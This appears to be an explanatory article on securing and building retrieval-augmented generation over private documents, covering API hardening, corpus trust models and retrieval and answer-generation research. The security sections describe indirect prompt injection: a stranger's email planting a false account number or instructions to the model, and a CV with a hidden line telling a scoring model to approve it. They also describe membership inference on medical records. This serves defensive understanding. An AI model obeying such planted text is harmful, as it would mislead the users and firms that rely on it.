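# Retrieval-augmented generation after API hardening: giving language models access to private documents

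## What API hardening protects and what private documents add

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents outside its training data. When a question arrives, software searches a collection of documents (the corpus), selects passages that look relevant and gives them to the model along with the question. Organisations use RAG to build assistants that answer from mail, contracts, patient records and other files that are not on the public web. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, counted RAG among the "core practices for grounding model outputs" in its 2025 list for language-model applications, as quoted by the security vendor IronCore Labs.

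Many organisations that adopt RAG first connect a model to their software, then secure the interface through which the software calls it (API hardening), and only then add private documents. This order is common practice and not a recognised standard, though official advice partly supports it. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), and five partner agencies released guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems in which a model takes actions as well as answering. The law firm A&O Shearman summarises their recommendation as building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. A firm that secures a plain chatbot before giving it access to private files does start with the lower-risk task, but it runs into trouble if it still relies on the chatbot's original list of threats after adding the files.

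### Models, prompts and interfaces

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers gather a very large body of writing, split it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjust the model's numerical parameters until it predicts well which token comes next. In use, the model takes a piece of text *x*, the prompt, and produces an answer *y* token by token. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the probability of an answer as a product with one factor for each token:

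p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token depends on the prompt, the tokens before it and the model's parameters. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, and it has to hold the standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. If an assistant seems to remember yesterday's conversation, that is because software has copied some of it back into the prompt.

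A model's parameters therefore can't reflect information that wasn't in its training data. Examples are a contract signed last week, after training stopped, and a salary review of any date that never left a firm's own server. If someone asks about such information, the model still produces a continuation, and Arzanipour and colleagues warn that it may be confident and wrong; one of their examples is a question about today's Nasdaq price. A firm can train the model further on its own files or paste whole files into the prompt. RAG instead leaves the parameters unchanged and supplies a few passages for each question. In the notation above, *x* was the question *q* and becomes the pair (*q*, *D*), where *D* stands for the retrieved passages.

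An application programming interface (API) defines how one program sends requests to another. A model API accepts a prompt and returns the model's text. A firm that rents a model calls the provider's API and usually builds its own interface, through which employees or customers reach the assistant. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, points out that such an application is therefore both a client and a server, and needs controls on both sides.

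### The measures of API hardening

OWASP maintains two relevant lists, one for APIs of every kind and one for applications built around language models. APIsec's *2023 OWASP API Top Ten* sets out the 2023 edition of the first, and OWASP (2026) released the current edition of the second in August. Neither is binding, and OWASP calls the API list an awareness document in release notes that Akamai quotes. The national cyber agencies' main text on the subject is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with six other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It is meant for organisations that run an externally developed system on their own premises or in a private cloud, and it excludes those that only use a system someone else has deployed. Most of its advice on interfaces still applies to a rented model.

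Authentication establishes who is calling. According to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?*, attackers can pose as legitimate users and gain their access when authentication fails. NSA and its partners recommend phishing-resistant multifactor authentication.

Once the system knows who the caller is, authorisation determines what that caller may do. Three of the ten entries on the API list concern authorisation failures. The top entry is broken object-level authorisation, in which a caller supplies the identifier of somebody else's record and the API returns the record without checking whose it is. Ordinary software should handle both authentication and authorisation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, advises that the model should never perform authentication and that authorisation decisions should always be made outside it, according to Campus Technology's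 *Cloud Security Alliance* (2024). If the model made an authorisation decision, anyone who could influence its output could also influence the decision.

An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer to the provider, so anyone who finds one in a shared file can send requests at the owner's expense. The NSA and its partners advise firms to limit and monitor the use of credentials, and to encrypt traffic so that nobody on the network can read the prompts.

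Rate limits cap the number of requests from one source in a given time. They help protect against what OWASP calls unbounded consumption, in which an attacker floods the service, runs up the bill or collects enough answers to build a copy of the model. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Respan also recommends a hard spending limit, because a cap on requests is not enough where single requests can be expensive.

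Input checks reject requests that are too long, malformed or suspicious. The NSA and its partners list them as a way to reduce prompt injection, the practice of writing text that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions. They work well on size and format but much less well on meaning. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises caution about filters for known phrases because an attacker can rephrase the same attack in endlessly many ways.

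Output checks matter because other programs often process the model's text. A browser may execute a script in an answer, or a server may run a command in it. OWASP classifies this risk as improper output handling.

Logging lets a security team notice an attack and reconstruct it, though it doesn't prevent one by itself. NSA and its partners want records of inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and they treat rapid or repetitive inputs as a possible sign of an automated attack. David C says attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed calls can reveal one early.

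Most of these measures act on traffic as it crosses an interface. They check the caller's identity and rights, limit the number of requests, and validate the form of text inputs and outputs. They provide most of the protection a plain chatbot needs.

### A firm with three kinds of documents

Suppose a medium-sized firm has done all this and now wants its assistant to answer from internal documents. It connects three sources, which differ as much in who can write to them as in who can read them.

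| Source | Who can write to it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| HR folder (salaries, sick leave, appraisals) | HR officers | HR officers |
| Project files | Members of each project, some of them outside contractors | Members of that project |
| Incoming mail | Anyone who knows an employee's address | The recipient |

A document from any of these sources passes through six stages on its way into an answer. The stages follow *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), with slightly plainer names.

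1. Sources: the folder, the project drives and the mailboxes hold the raw documents.
2. Indexing: software cuts each document into passages and enters them in an index, a data structure that makes them searchable.
3. Retrieval: when a question comes in, a component called the retriever selects the passages that match it best.
4. Prompt assembly: software joins the operator's instructions, the question and the selected passages into one prompt.
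5. Generation: the model produces an answer from that prompt.
6. Response: the application delivers the answer to the user, and staff correct the system if the answer turns out to be harmful.

Indexing normally happens long before anyone asks anything, and without any user taking part. A hardened API has no counterpart to it.

### A party that never logs in

A trust model describes who takes part in a system, what each party can do, and what the system relies on each party not to do. A hardened API without retrieval has only three parties: an operator who writes the standing instructions, a user who writes the question, and a model that produces the answer. Risks therefore come from the user or the model. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* divides the risks of a basic chatbot in roughly the same way, separating deliberate abuse from biased, false or off-topic answers. The firm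 has a login for every user and a contract with the operator, unless it is the operator itself.

Retrieval adds the corpus as an asset to protect. It also adds a new party, which is anyone who can write a document that gets into the index. In the example firm, that includes anyone with an email account.

Suppose a stranger writes to an employee in purchasing and claims to represent one of the firm's suppliers. The indexing software processes the message like any other. When the employee later asks the assistant for that supplier's payment details, the retriever selects the stranger's message because it closely matches the question. The prompt now contains text from someone the firm has never identified. That text might include a false account number, instructions addressed to the model, or both.

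All the controls have worked correctly. The employee has proved her identity and is allowed to read her own mail. Her single request is far below the rate limit. Her question is ordinary, so it passes the input check, and the log records it under her name. The only request came from her, the victim, so authentication and rate limits never applied to the attacker.

Nothing guarantees that the model will treat the message only as information. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for data. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never executes the contents of the field. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, since they only predict the next token. In the formula above, instructions, question and passages likewise all enter through the single variable *x*. In his example, a job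 candidate hides a line of text in a CV, telling the model that scores it to approve the application. Developers can label the passages as data and train models to prioritise the operator's instructions. He accepts that such techniques make an attack harder, but thinks it likely that none will ever prevent it as reliably as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

He proposes to regard the model as a confused deputy, a program that holds privileges and that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. The description fits the firm's assistant well, because it may be able to open the HR folder and a project drive, which the stranger cannot.

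The input checks can be extended to documents, so that each one is screened before it enters the index. This is worth doing, but it has the same weakness as phrase filters, because a politely worded message with a wrong account number contains no suspicious phrase. Xu and colleagues observe that two defences inside the model, detecting injections and training it to behave well, can reduce harm once a passage has reached it, but that neither prevents someone from corrupting the corpus, manipulating retrieval or extracting private content.

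It is much less clear how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory. Xu and colleagues collected 64 papers on attacks, and in 42 of them the attack starts by planting or altering content before retrieval. That count reflects where researchers have found openings and is little evidence of what criminals do. The OWASP list is also a poor guide to frequency. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition but would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts. According to Respan, practitioners' votes carried three quarters of the weight and a set of 6,639 classified incidents carried the rest. OWASP's explanation for the low count is that teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried so far, in which case a firm that indexes mail from strangers would be at risk if more attackers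 began to try.

### The legitimate user as a risk

The corpus also changes what logged-in users can reach. A request to an ordinary API identifies a specific record, so the API can check whether the user is allowed to see it. When a user asks a question in plain English, the retriever chooses the documents. Suppose an intern asks what project managers earn. If the retriever runs under a single service account with access to everything, it will find the answer in the HR folder. The intern has not broken into anything and may not even know the folder exists. OWASP's list of language-model risks has covered such weaknesses since 2025 under "vector and embedding weaknesses", an entry that SC Media shows in ninth place in the 2026 edition.

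Withholding a document does not always protect the information in it, and the person who extracts that information may hold a valid account. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a user who asks a medical assistant carefully chosen questions to find out whether a certain diagnosis appears in its index, and so learns something about a named patient without seeing the record.

API hardening also helps protect private documents. Authentication establishes who is asking, which the system must know to decide which documents a question may reach. Rate limits slow down anyone who tries to copy the corpus one question at a time, and the logs preserve the pattern of questions. *Securing RAG* (2025) accordingly combines retrieval-specific measures with existing general security guidelines. The firm still has to pass the employee's identity from the login to the retriever, so that the search for the intern's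 question excludes the HR folder.

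## How the system finds passages for a question

Suppose a contractor saves a progress report, a 30-page PDF, to the example firm's shared drive for a building project called Heron. A section on page 12, headed "Pumps", contains the sentence "The supplier has moved delivery to 14 June." A month later, a project manager asks the assistant, "When do the Heron pumps arrive?" To answer, the system has to find that sentence in everything the firm has indexed.

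A firm with few documents could skip the search and put them all in the prompt. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends this for collections smaller than 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. A medium-sized firm's mail alone soon exceeds that limit.

### Parsing and splitting

Software first has to turn the PDF into plain text, a step called parsing. A PDF records where each character stands on the page but often not which characters form a heading, a column or a table row, so the parser has to infer these. If it gets the report's price table wrong, a figure can end up beside the wrong item, and no later step will correct it. Scanned pages contain images instead of characters, so the parser needs optical character recognition to extract their text. Without it, the signed annex at the end of the report enters the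 index as blank pages that no search can find. Recognition also makes errors. If it turns the part number HX-204 into HX-2O4, with a letter O, an exact search for the number fails even though the page looks fine on screen.

The system then divides the text into passages, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens. Short passages let the system give the model only the relevant part of a file. They are also easier to match to a question, since a single embedding for all 30 pages would have to represent pumps, budgets and site safety at once. The simplest splitter cuts after a fixed number of tokens, wherever that falls, but cutting where a section ends seems to work better.

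Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, tested whether cutting documents at section boundaries improves retrieval, using 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 research papers. They removed the headings, had a language model infer where the sections began, and compared passages cut at those points with fixed-length passages of the same average size. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the first ten results cover more of the evidence and place it nearer the top. Cutting at sections raised it by 0.041, to 0.403, on the Wikipedia articles and by 0.019, to 0.117, on the papers. These gains are small, and both collections consist of long, well-organised English prose, whereas other documents, such as email threads, may have no sections to cut at.

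The system then stores each passage in the index with its file name, date and access rights. If the firm's splitter uses fixed lengths and cuts the Heron report just below the heading "Pumps", the passage with the delivery date will contain neither "Heron" nor "pumps".

### Keyword search

Keyword search compares the words of the question with the words of each passage. It uses an inverted index, which lists for every word the passages that contain it and how often, much like the index at the back of a book. The usual scoring formula is BM25. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, trace its theory to work of the 1970s and 1980s, yet *Latent Terms* (2026) still describes it as "surprisingly competitive" against neural methods. The score of a passage is a sum with one term for each word *t* of the question:

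BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

IDF(t) = ln[(N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) + 1]

- Q is the question and D is the passage.
- f(t, D) is the number of times *t* occurs in D.
- |D| is the length of D in words, and avgdl is the average passage length in the corpus.
- N is the number of passages in the corpus, and n(t) is the number that contain *t*.
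- k₁ limits how much a repeated word can add. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives 1.5 as its typical value.
- b, typically 0.75, sets the correction for length. At 1 the formula corrects fully for it and at 0 it ignores it, as *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) explains.

IDF stands for inverse document frequency and gives rare words more weight. If the firm has 100,000 passages, of which 40 contain "Heron" and 20,000 contain "when", the two words get weights of 7.81 and 1.61. Some versions of the formula, including the one in *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization* (2026), omit the "+ 1", which gives a negative weight to any word found in more than half of the passages.

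In a passage of average length, the rest of the formula equals 1 for a word that occurs once, 1.43 for one that occurs twice, and 2.17 for one that occurs ten times. It stays below 2.5 however often the word occurs.

BM25 works best on names and codes. In Anthropic's example, someone asks a support database about "Error code TS-999". An embedding model might return text about error codes in general, while keyword search looks for that exact string. But BM25 cannot match synonyms. The project manager's question shares only the word "the" with the sentence about the delivery date, and BM25 gives such a common word almost no weight.

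### Search by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, often with a thousand entries or more. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖) = Σ qᵢpᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σpᵢ²)

Here *q* is the question's vector, *p* is the passage's vector, and qᵢ and pᵢ are their *i*-th entries. The dot product q · p multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most current models scale every vector to length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine.

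The standard design is the dual encoder. One encoder produces vectors for questions and another, often the same network, produces them for passages, and neither receives the other's text. Developers train the encoders on many pairs of a question and a passage that answers it. At each training step they embed a batch of such pairs and compute a loss for every question, which *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) writes in this form:

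L = −ln( exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / [exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, p⁻)/τ)] )

The function *s* is the similarity, p⁺ is the right passage, and the sum runs over wrong passages p⁻, which are usually those for other questions in the batch. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. If τ is 0.05, the right passage has a similarity of 0.80 and the only wrong passage has a similarity of 0.70, the loss is 0.13. Swapping the two similarities would raise it to 2.13. Training adjusts the encoders' parameters to lower the loss, which moves questions towards their own passages and away from the rest.

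After training, the system embeds every passage once and stores the vectors. The vectors need protection because an attacker may be able to reconstruct text from them. For each new question, the system runs the question encoder once and searches the stored vectors. "Arrive" and "delivery" are close in meaning, so this search may find the Heron passage that keyword search missed.

Internal names and codes remain a problem. In public text, "heron" usually means the bird, so a model trained on that text may not recognise it as an internal name. A vector that summarises a whole passage may also retain little information about one part number. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls this effect of compression "lexical collapse".

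Comparing the question with every stored vector always finds the nearest passages, but takes longer as the corpus grows. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One method groups the vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centres are nearest to the question. With a million passages in 1,000 equal clusters, searching ten clusters takes 1,000 comparisons with centres and 10,000 with passages, about 1 per cent of the comparisons in a full search. The search misses any good passages in the other clusters. Another method links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows these links towards the question, but it can get stuck before it reaches the best match. Engineers choose how many clusters to search or how many links to follow. They can measure how many passages the faster search misses by comparing its results with those of a full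 search on a sample of questions.

A system can also narrow the search by document section, but this can discard much of the relevant evidence. Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested a system that chose the five sections closest to the question and then ranked the passages within them. Among about 22,000 sections of research papers, the first step kept a section with the right evidence for only 17 to 20 per cent of questions. The final score was lower on both of their collections than with a plain search over all passages.

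### Merging two rankings

Many systems run both searches, which leaves them with two ranked lists whose scores are on different scales. A BM25 score of 9 and a cosine of 0.7 can't sensibly be added. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by discarding the scores and using only the ranks. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, define the fused score of a document *d* as

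RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + r(d))

where r(d) is the rank of *d* in one list, the sum runs over the lists, and *k* is a constant that they set at 60. (This *k* has nothing to do with the *k* in recall at *k*, which counts results.) A passage that comes 1st by keywords and 5th by embeddings scores 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318. One that comes 2nd in both lists scores 2/62 = 0.0323 and wins.

The constant *k* reduces the advantage of a single very high rank. With *k* at 0, the first passage would score 1.2 and the second 1.0, reversing the order. Any constant above 1 puts the second passage ahead. In a pilot test that merged 30 rankings, Cormack and colleagues found that 60 was near-optimal but that the choice was "not critical". Average precision, a measure of ranking quality, was 0.2123 with *k* at 10, 0.2145 at 60 and 0.2142 at 100. A firm usually merges two lists, so that test is only a rough guide.

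The formula can rank passages too low when a question contains a code. A passage that keyword search ranks 1st and embedding search does not return scores 1/61, or 0.0164. Every passage in the top 61 of both lists scores higher. For a question about HX-204, the only passage with the right part number may therefore be well down the merged list, which is a good reason to pass a long list to the next stage.

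### Reranking

Embedding search summarises each passage before the question is asked. A reranker is usually a cross-encoder, a network that takes the question and one passage joined into a single text and returns a relevance score. Each word of the question can affect how the network weighs each word of the passage. This makes it easier to recognise that "moved delivery to 14 June" answers a question about arrival, while a sentence on how to unpack pumps when they arrive does not.

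Reranking takes a lot of computation, because the network must run once for every passage and can't start until the question comes in. Developers therefore rerank only a shortlist from a first search, and the reranker can't recover a passage that this search left out. Anthropic retrieved 150 passages and kept the best 20 after reranking. Kuehlkamp and colleagues reranked 50, and for passages cut at sections and labelled with their headings, the score rose from 0.413 to 0.474 on Wikipedia and from 0.125 to 0.165 on the research papers. These gains were larger than any they got from changing how they split the documents.

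### Passages cut from their context

The date in the Heron report is hard to find because the splitter separated it from the words that explain it. This problem is worse in legal texts, where a passage may make little sense without the provision it refers to. *CRAwLeR* (2026) deals with such cross-references in legal retrieval. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) introduced ConTEB, a benchmark of questions that need information from elsewhere in the document. Standard retrieval methods did much worse on it, but methods that include this context did not.

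Anthropic's remedy adds the context as text. A language model receives the whole document and one passage, and writes a note of 50 to 100 tokens explaining how the passage fits into the document. The system puts this note in front of the passage before building the embedding and the keyword index. Anthropic tested the method on code, fiction and scientific papers and counted how many relevant passages were missing from the first 20 results.

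| System | Relevant passages missing from the first 20 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of plain passages | 5.7% |
| Embeddings with context notes | 3.7% |
| The same, plus keyword search with context notes | 2.9% |
| The same, plus a reranker | 1.9% |

The fall from 3.7 to 2.9 per cent combines the effect of the notes with that of adding keyword search. The figures also come from a vendor that sells the model used in the method. Later work supports the idea but suggests a smaller benefit. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for the ATLAS particle-physics experiment, whose internal wiki probably resembles a firm's files more than fiction does. There, adding context notes to an ordinary embedding model helped more than training the model further on the wiki, and doing both worked best.

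Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested the notes under stricter conditions. On the research papers, fixed-length passages scored 0.098 without notes and 0.114 with them, but passages cut at sections scored 0.117 without notes. Passages cut at sections and preceded by the document's title and headings scored highest, at 0.125. To check that the content of the headings mattered, the researchers tried headings from unrelated documents, which didn't improve the score on Wikipedia and lowered it on the papers.

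For the Heron report, a line such as "Heron progress report > Pumps" would restore the two words that the passage lost. Creating this line takes no language model if the file has proper headings. Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested only embedding search, so their result doesn't show how much the notes help keyword search. They also found that the notes did harm when they took up space in a short prompt. A firm can avoid this by using the notes for the search and giving the model the original passage.

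A different approach adds context inside the embedding model. In late chunking, the model processes the whole document before the software divides it into passages and averages the token vectors within each one, so each passage's vector reflects the surrounding text. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that this kind of embedding improved search across a corpus by 16 to 27 per cent, depending on the model, when each passage held a single statement. Passages that followed the document's structure gained less, presumably because they had lost less context. *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (2026) reports a gain of up to 2.45 points out of 100 on ConTEB over an earlier method of training for context. But Kuehlkamp and colleagues cite a test on questions about Covid in which simple late chunking lost 21 points.

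### Old versions and scattered answers

In April the contractor files a revised report that moves delivery to 28 June. The two versions are almost identical, so they get almost the same scores, and neither BM25 nor cosine similarity favours the newer one. The retriever may return either date or both. Duplicates can also push everything else out of the shortlist, as when twenty people on a mail thread quote the same message. A better embedding model won't delete old versions from the index or merge near-identical passages, so that has to be done separately. Where the firm must keep old versions, the retriever needs their dates and status as well as their text.

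Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. If a director asks which projects had late deliveries this year, and the evidence is spread across 50 reports, a system that passes on 20 passages can include at most 40 per cent of it. Context notes don't solve this. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that they work within one document, so the search still returns disconnected fragments. It proposes combining material on a topic from different documents into new passages before indexing.

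### How much a single vector can represent

Questions that require a particular combination of passages may be hard for embedding search even when the combination is small. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on what vectors of a given size can do. Take *n* passages and all possible sets of *k* of them; the number of such sets is C(n, k). For each set, there should be a question vector that scores every member above every non-member by a gap of at least 2γ. If the vectors have length 1 and *d* entries, this is possible only if

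d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof compares volumes. The question vectors for any two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All the balls must fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ balls can fit.

For a million passages and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 entries for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 entries, so the bound rules out little that the firm is likely to need. However, Weller and colleagues think real models need far more entries than the bound suggests. When they optimised vectors directly for the task, without using language, 45 entries were enough for all pairs of only 626 documents.

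They then built a dataset, LIMIT, to test actual models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Exactly two documents answer each question. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, because these form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give each question a different pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents. The table gives the share of the right documents that appear in the first 100 results on the full set and in the first two on the small one.

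| Method | Full set, first 100 | Small set, first 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8% | 19.0% |

The last three are single-vector models. Their failure on such simple questions is striking, but the theorem does not explain it. Weller and colleagues report that 12 entries are enough to represent the small set, and these models have 3,072 or more. BM25's success also needs qualifying, because the questions repeat the documents' wording. When the researchers replaced the liked things with synonyms, BM25's score on the small set fell by more than 89 per cent, and it did worse than most single-vector models.

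In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and, for each test question, computed a question vector that ranked the known answers as high as possible. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, these vectors found more than 95 per cent of the right documents, whereas trained question encoders rarely found more than half. The computation had access to the answers, so its results are an optimistic ceiling, but they indicate that the document vectors are good enough for accurate retrieval and that training fails to produce the right question vectors. After training on LIMIT questions, Qwen3 Embedding found 6.8 per cent of the right documents for new questions, while GTE-ModernColBERT found 99.8 per cent.

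GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model. For each token of the question, it finds the highest similarity to any token of the document, then adds up these maxima, so one distinctive word can still affect the score. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that some tasks require exponentially large single vectors but only moderately sized multi-vector embeddings. This is consistent with the results of Wikum and colleagues, who measured existing benchmarks and did not claim that size could never matter. Multi-vector retrieval needs a much larger index than single-vector retrieval.

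Rerankers can also solve the task. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it answered every question correctly. In a corpus of 100,000 passages, however, the first search must find the right ones before a reranker can help, so the firm has good reason to keep keyword search alongside its embeddings. The firm also cannot rely on a leaderboard to choose the embedding model. Qwen3 Embedding scored highest on BEIR, a standard set of retrieval tests, but second-lowest on LIMIT among the six single-vector models that Weller and colleagues compared.

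## How the model answers from the passages

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, coined the name RAG for a system that joined a retriever to a text generator. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained the system with five or ten retrieved passages per question. The generator, a model called BART with 400 million parameters, read each passage separately, together with the question. The system then combined the results:

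p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer, and the sum runs over the retrieved passages *z*. The first factor, p(z | x), is the passage's retrieval probability, which grows with the dot product of the question and passage vectors. The second is the probability that the generator produces the answer when given that passage.

Suppose the question about the Heron pumps retrieves two passages. The delivery notice has a retrieval probability of 0.7, and with the notice as input, the generator gives "14 June" a probability of 0.9. A guide to unpacking pumps has a retrieval probability of 0.3, and with the guide as input, the same answer has a probability of 0.1. The answer's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The guide could add at most 0.3 to this total, because its retrieval probability is 0.3.

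This version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that a single passage supports the whole answer. Lewis and colleagues also built RAG-Token, which takes the sum again for every token:

p(y | x) ≈ Π Σ p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The difference between RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token matters when an answer needs two passages. For example, an answer might have two tokens and draw on two passages, each with a retrieval probability of 0.5. If the first token has a probability of 0.9 given one passage and 0.1 given the other, and the second token has 0.1 and 0.9, RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. RAG-Token gives each token a probability of 0.5, so the answer gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

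### Assembling the prompt

Most current systems have dropped the weighted sum. They join all the selected passages into one prompt, and the model writes one answer from them. This lets the model compare passages, such as two versions of the same report. But the retrieval probability no longer limits how much a passage can contribute. The retriever's score determines whether a passage gets into the prompt and perhaps where it appears, and after that the passage's influence depends on the model.

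A prompt for the Heron question could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Answer from the passages below. After each claim, give the label of the passage that supports it. If the passages do not contain the answer, state that. |
| Passage P1 | Heron progress report, first version, section "Pumps": "The supplier has moved delivery to 14 June." |
| Passage P2 | Heron progress report, revised in April, section "Pumps": "The supplier has moved delivery to 28 June." |
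| Question | When do the Heron pumps arrive? |

A good answer gives 28 June, followed by the label P2. The application kept a list of labels and their files when it built the prompt, so it can turn P2 into a link to the revised report and reject any label that isn't on the list. It can't tell from the label whether the report supports the sentence, because the model predicts labels the same way it predicts any other token. Checking for that support requires a separate test of the answer's faithfulness.

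A model can also take a fact from its training and cite a passage that doesn't contain it. Lewis and colleagues found that, in one test, their system correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the questions for which none of the retrieved passages held the answer.

### Passages that distract

A retriever almost always returns some passages that don't answer the question. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* cites earlier experiments in which random passages did no harm, while passages on the right topic that lacked the answer made answers worse. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) also describes a score for this distracting effect. The experimenter gives the model the question *q* and a single irrelevant passage *p*, and measures how often it declines to answer:

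DE(p) = 1 − p(no response | q, p)

If the model declines 30 per cent of the time, the passage scores 0.7. A note on cleaning the Heron pumps would probably score higher than a canteen menu, and the retriever is also much more likely to select the note.

Random passages may sometimes do harm. *URAG* (2026) added ten randomly chosen documents from the same database to the ten that the system had retrieved. On two of three tasks, accuracy and certainty dropped sharply for most of the RAG methods tested. The third task, which the model already did well without retrieval, was unaffected. Harm is therefore more likely with questions about private documents, because the model never saw those documents in training and depends on retrieval to answer.

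A large software project, like a firm's files, contains many documents that are loosely related to any question. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested questions about such projects and found that adding irrelevant material made the answers notably worse. Putting the best passages first doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes cases in which the model answered correctly from the right passages alone but wrongly when distracting ones were added, even though a reranker had moved the right ones to the front. Including more passages makes the prompt more likely to contain the right one, but also more likely to mislead the model. A firm therefore has to test answers as well as searches when choosing how many passages to include.

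### Passages that contradict other evidence

A firm usually wants the model to trust the firm's documents over its training, since the documents are newer. But a model that readily follows passages will also follow wrong ones. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, measured this with 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for "insufficient information". Some ask for a US state's minimum wage on a given date. For each question, the researchers wrote a correct passage and two misleading ones that support the same wrong answer. One misleading passage is true but concerns another date, place or entity. The other is false and gives the wrong value for the date in the question.

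The experiment used six open-weight models and counted a question only if the model had answered it correctly without any passage. The rows with a correct passage include only questions that the model also answered correctly from that passage alone.

| Passages in the prompt | Answers that switched to the wrong option |
|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True, but about something else, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
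| False, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

Models chose the wrong option far more often when a false passage came before the correct one (38.1 per cent of cases) than when it came after (3.9 per cent).

The first version of the Heron report is "true, but about something else", because it correctly records what the supplier had promised at the time. The results suggest that the model will rarely be misled if the retriever also finds the revised version. But the passages in the experiment stated explicitly what they were about, and a passage cut from a report may not include a date. The system should therefore add the date when it assembles the prompt.

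Even explicit dates weren't always enough. In a separate test on 200 questions, the models recognised only 62.4 per cent of the true but inapplicable passages as inapplicable. Even when they recognised one, they chose its wrong answer 20.3 per cent of the time if they had no other passage. Telling the models to use only applicable passages and otherwise decline to answer roughly halved the errors from these passages, but mainly because the models declined far more often. It also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was present. The instruction in the Heron prompt may have the same drawback.

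These models were fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first. Stronger models may well do better. But a medical test in *Sieve and Sage* (2026) found a similar result to *MisleadQA*. Changing one document so that it contradicted the others cut a model's accuracy from 35.09 to 22.81 per cent.

### Passages that do not settle the question

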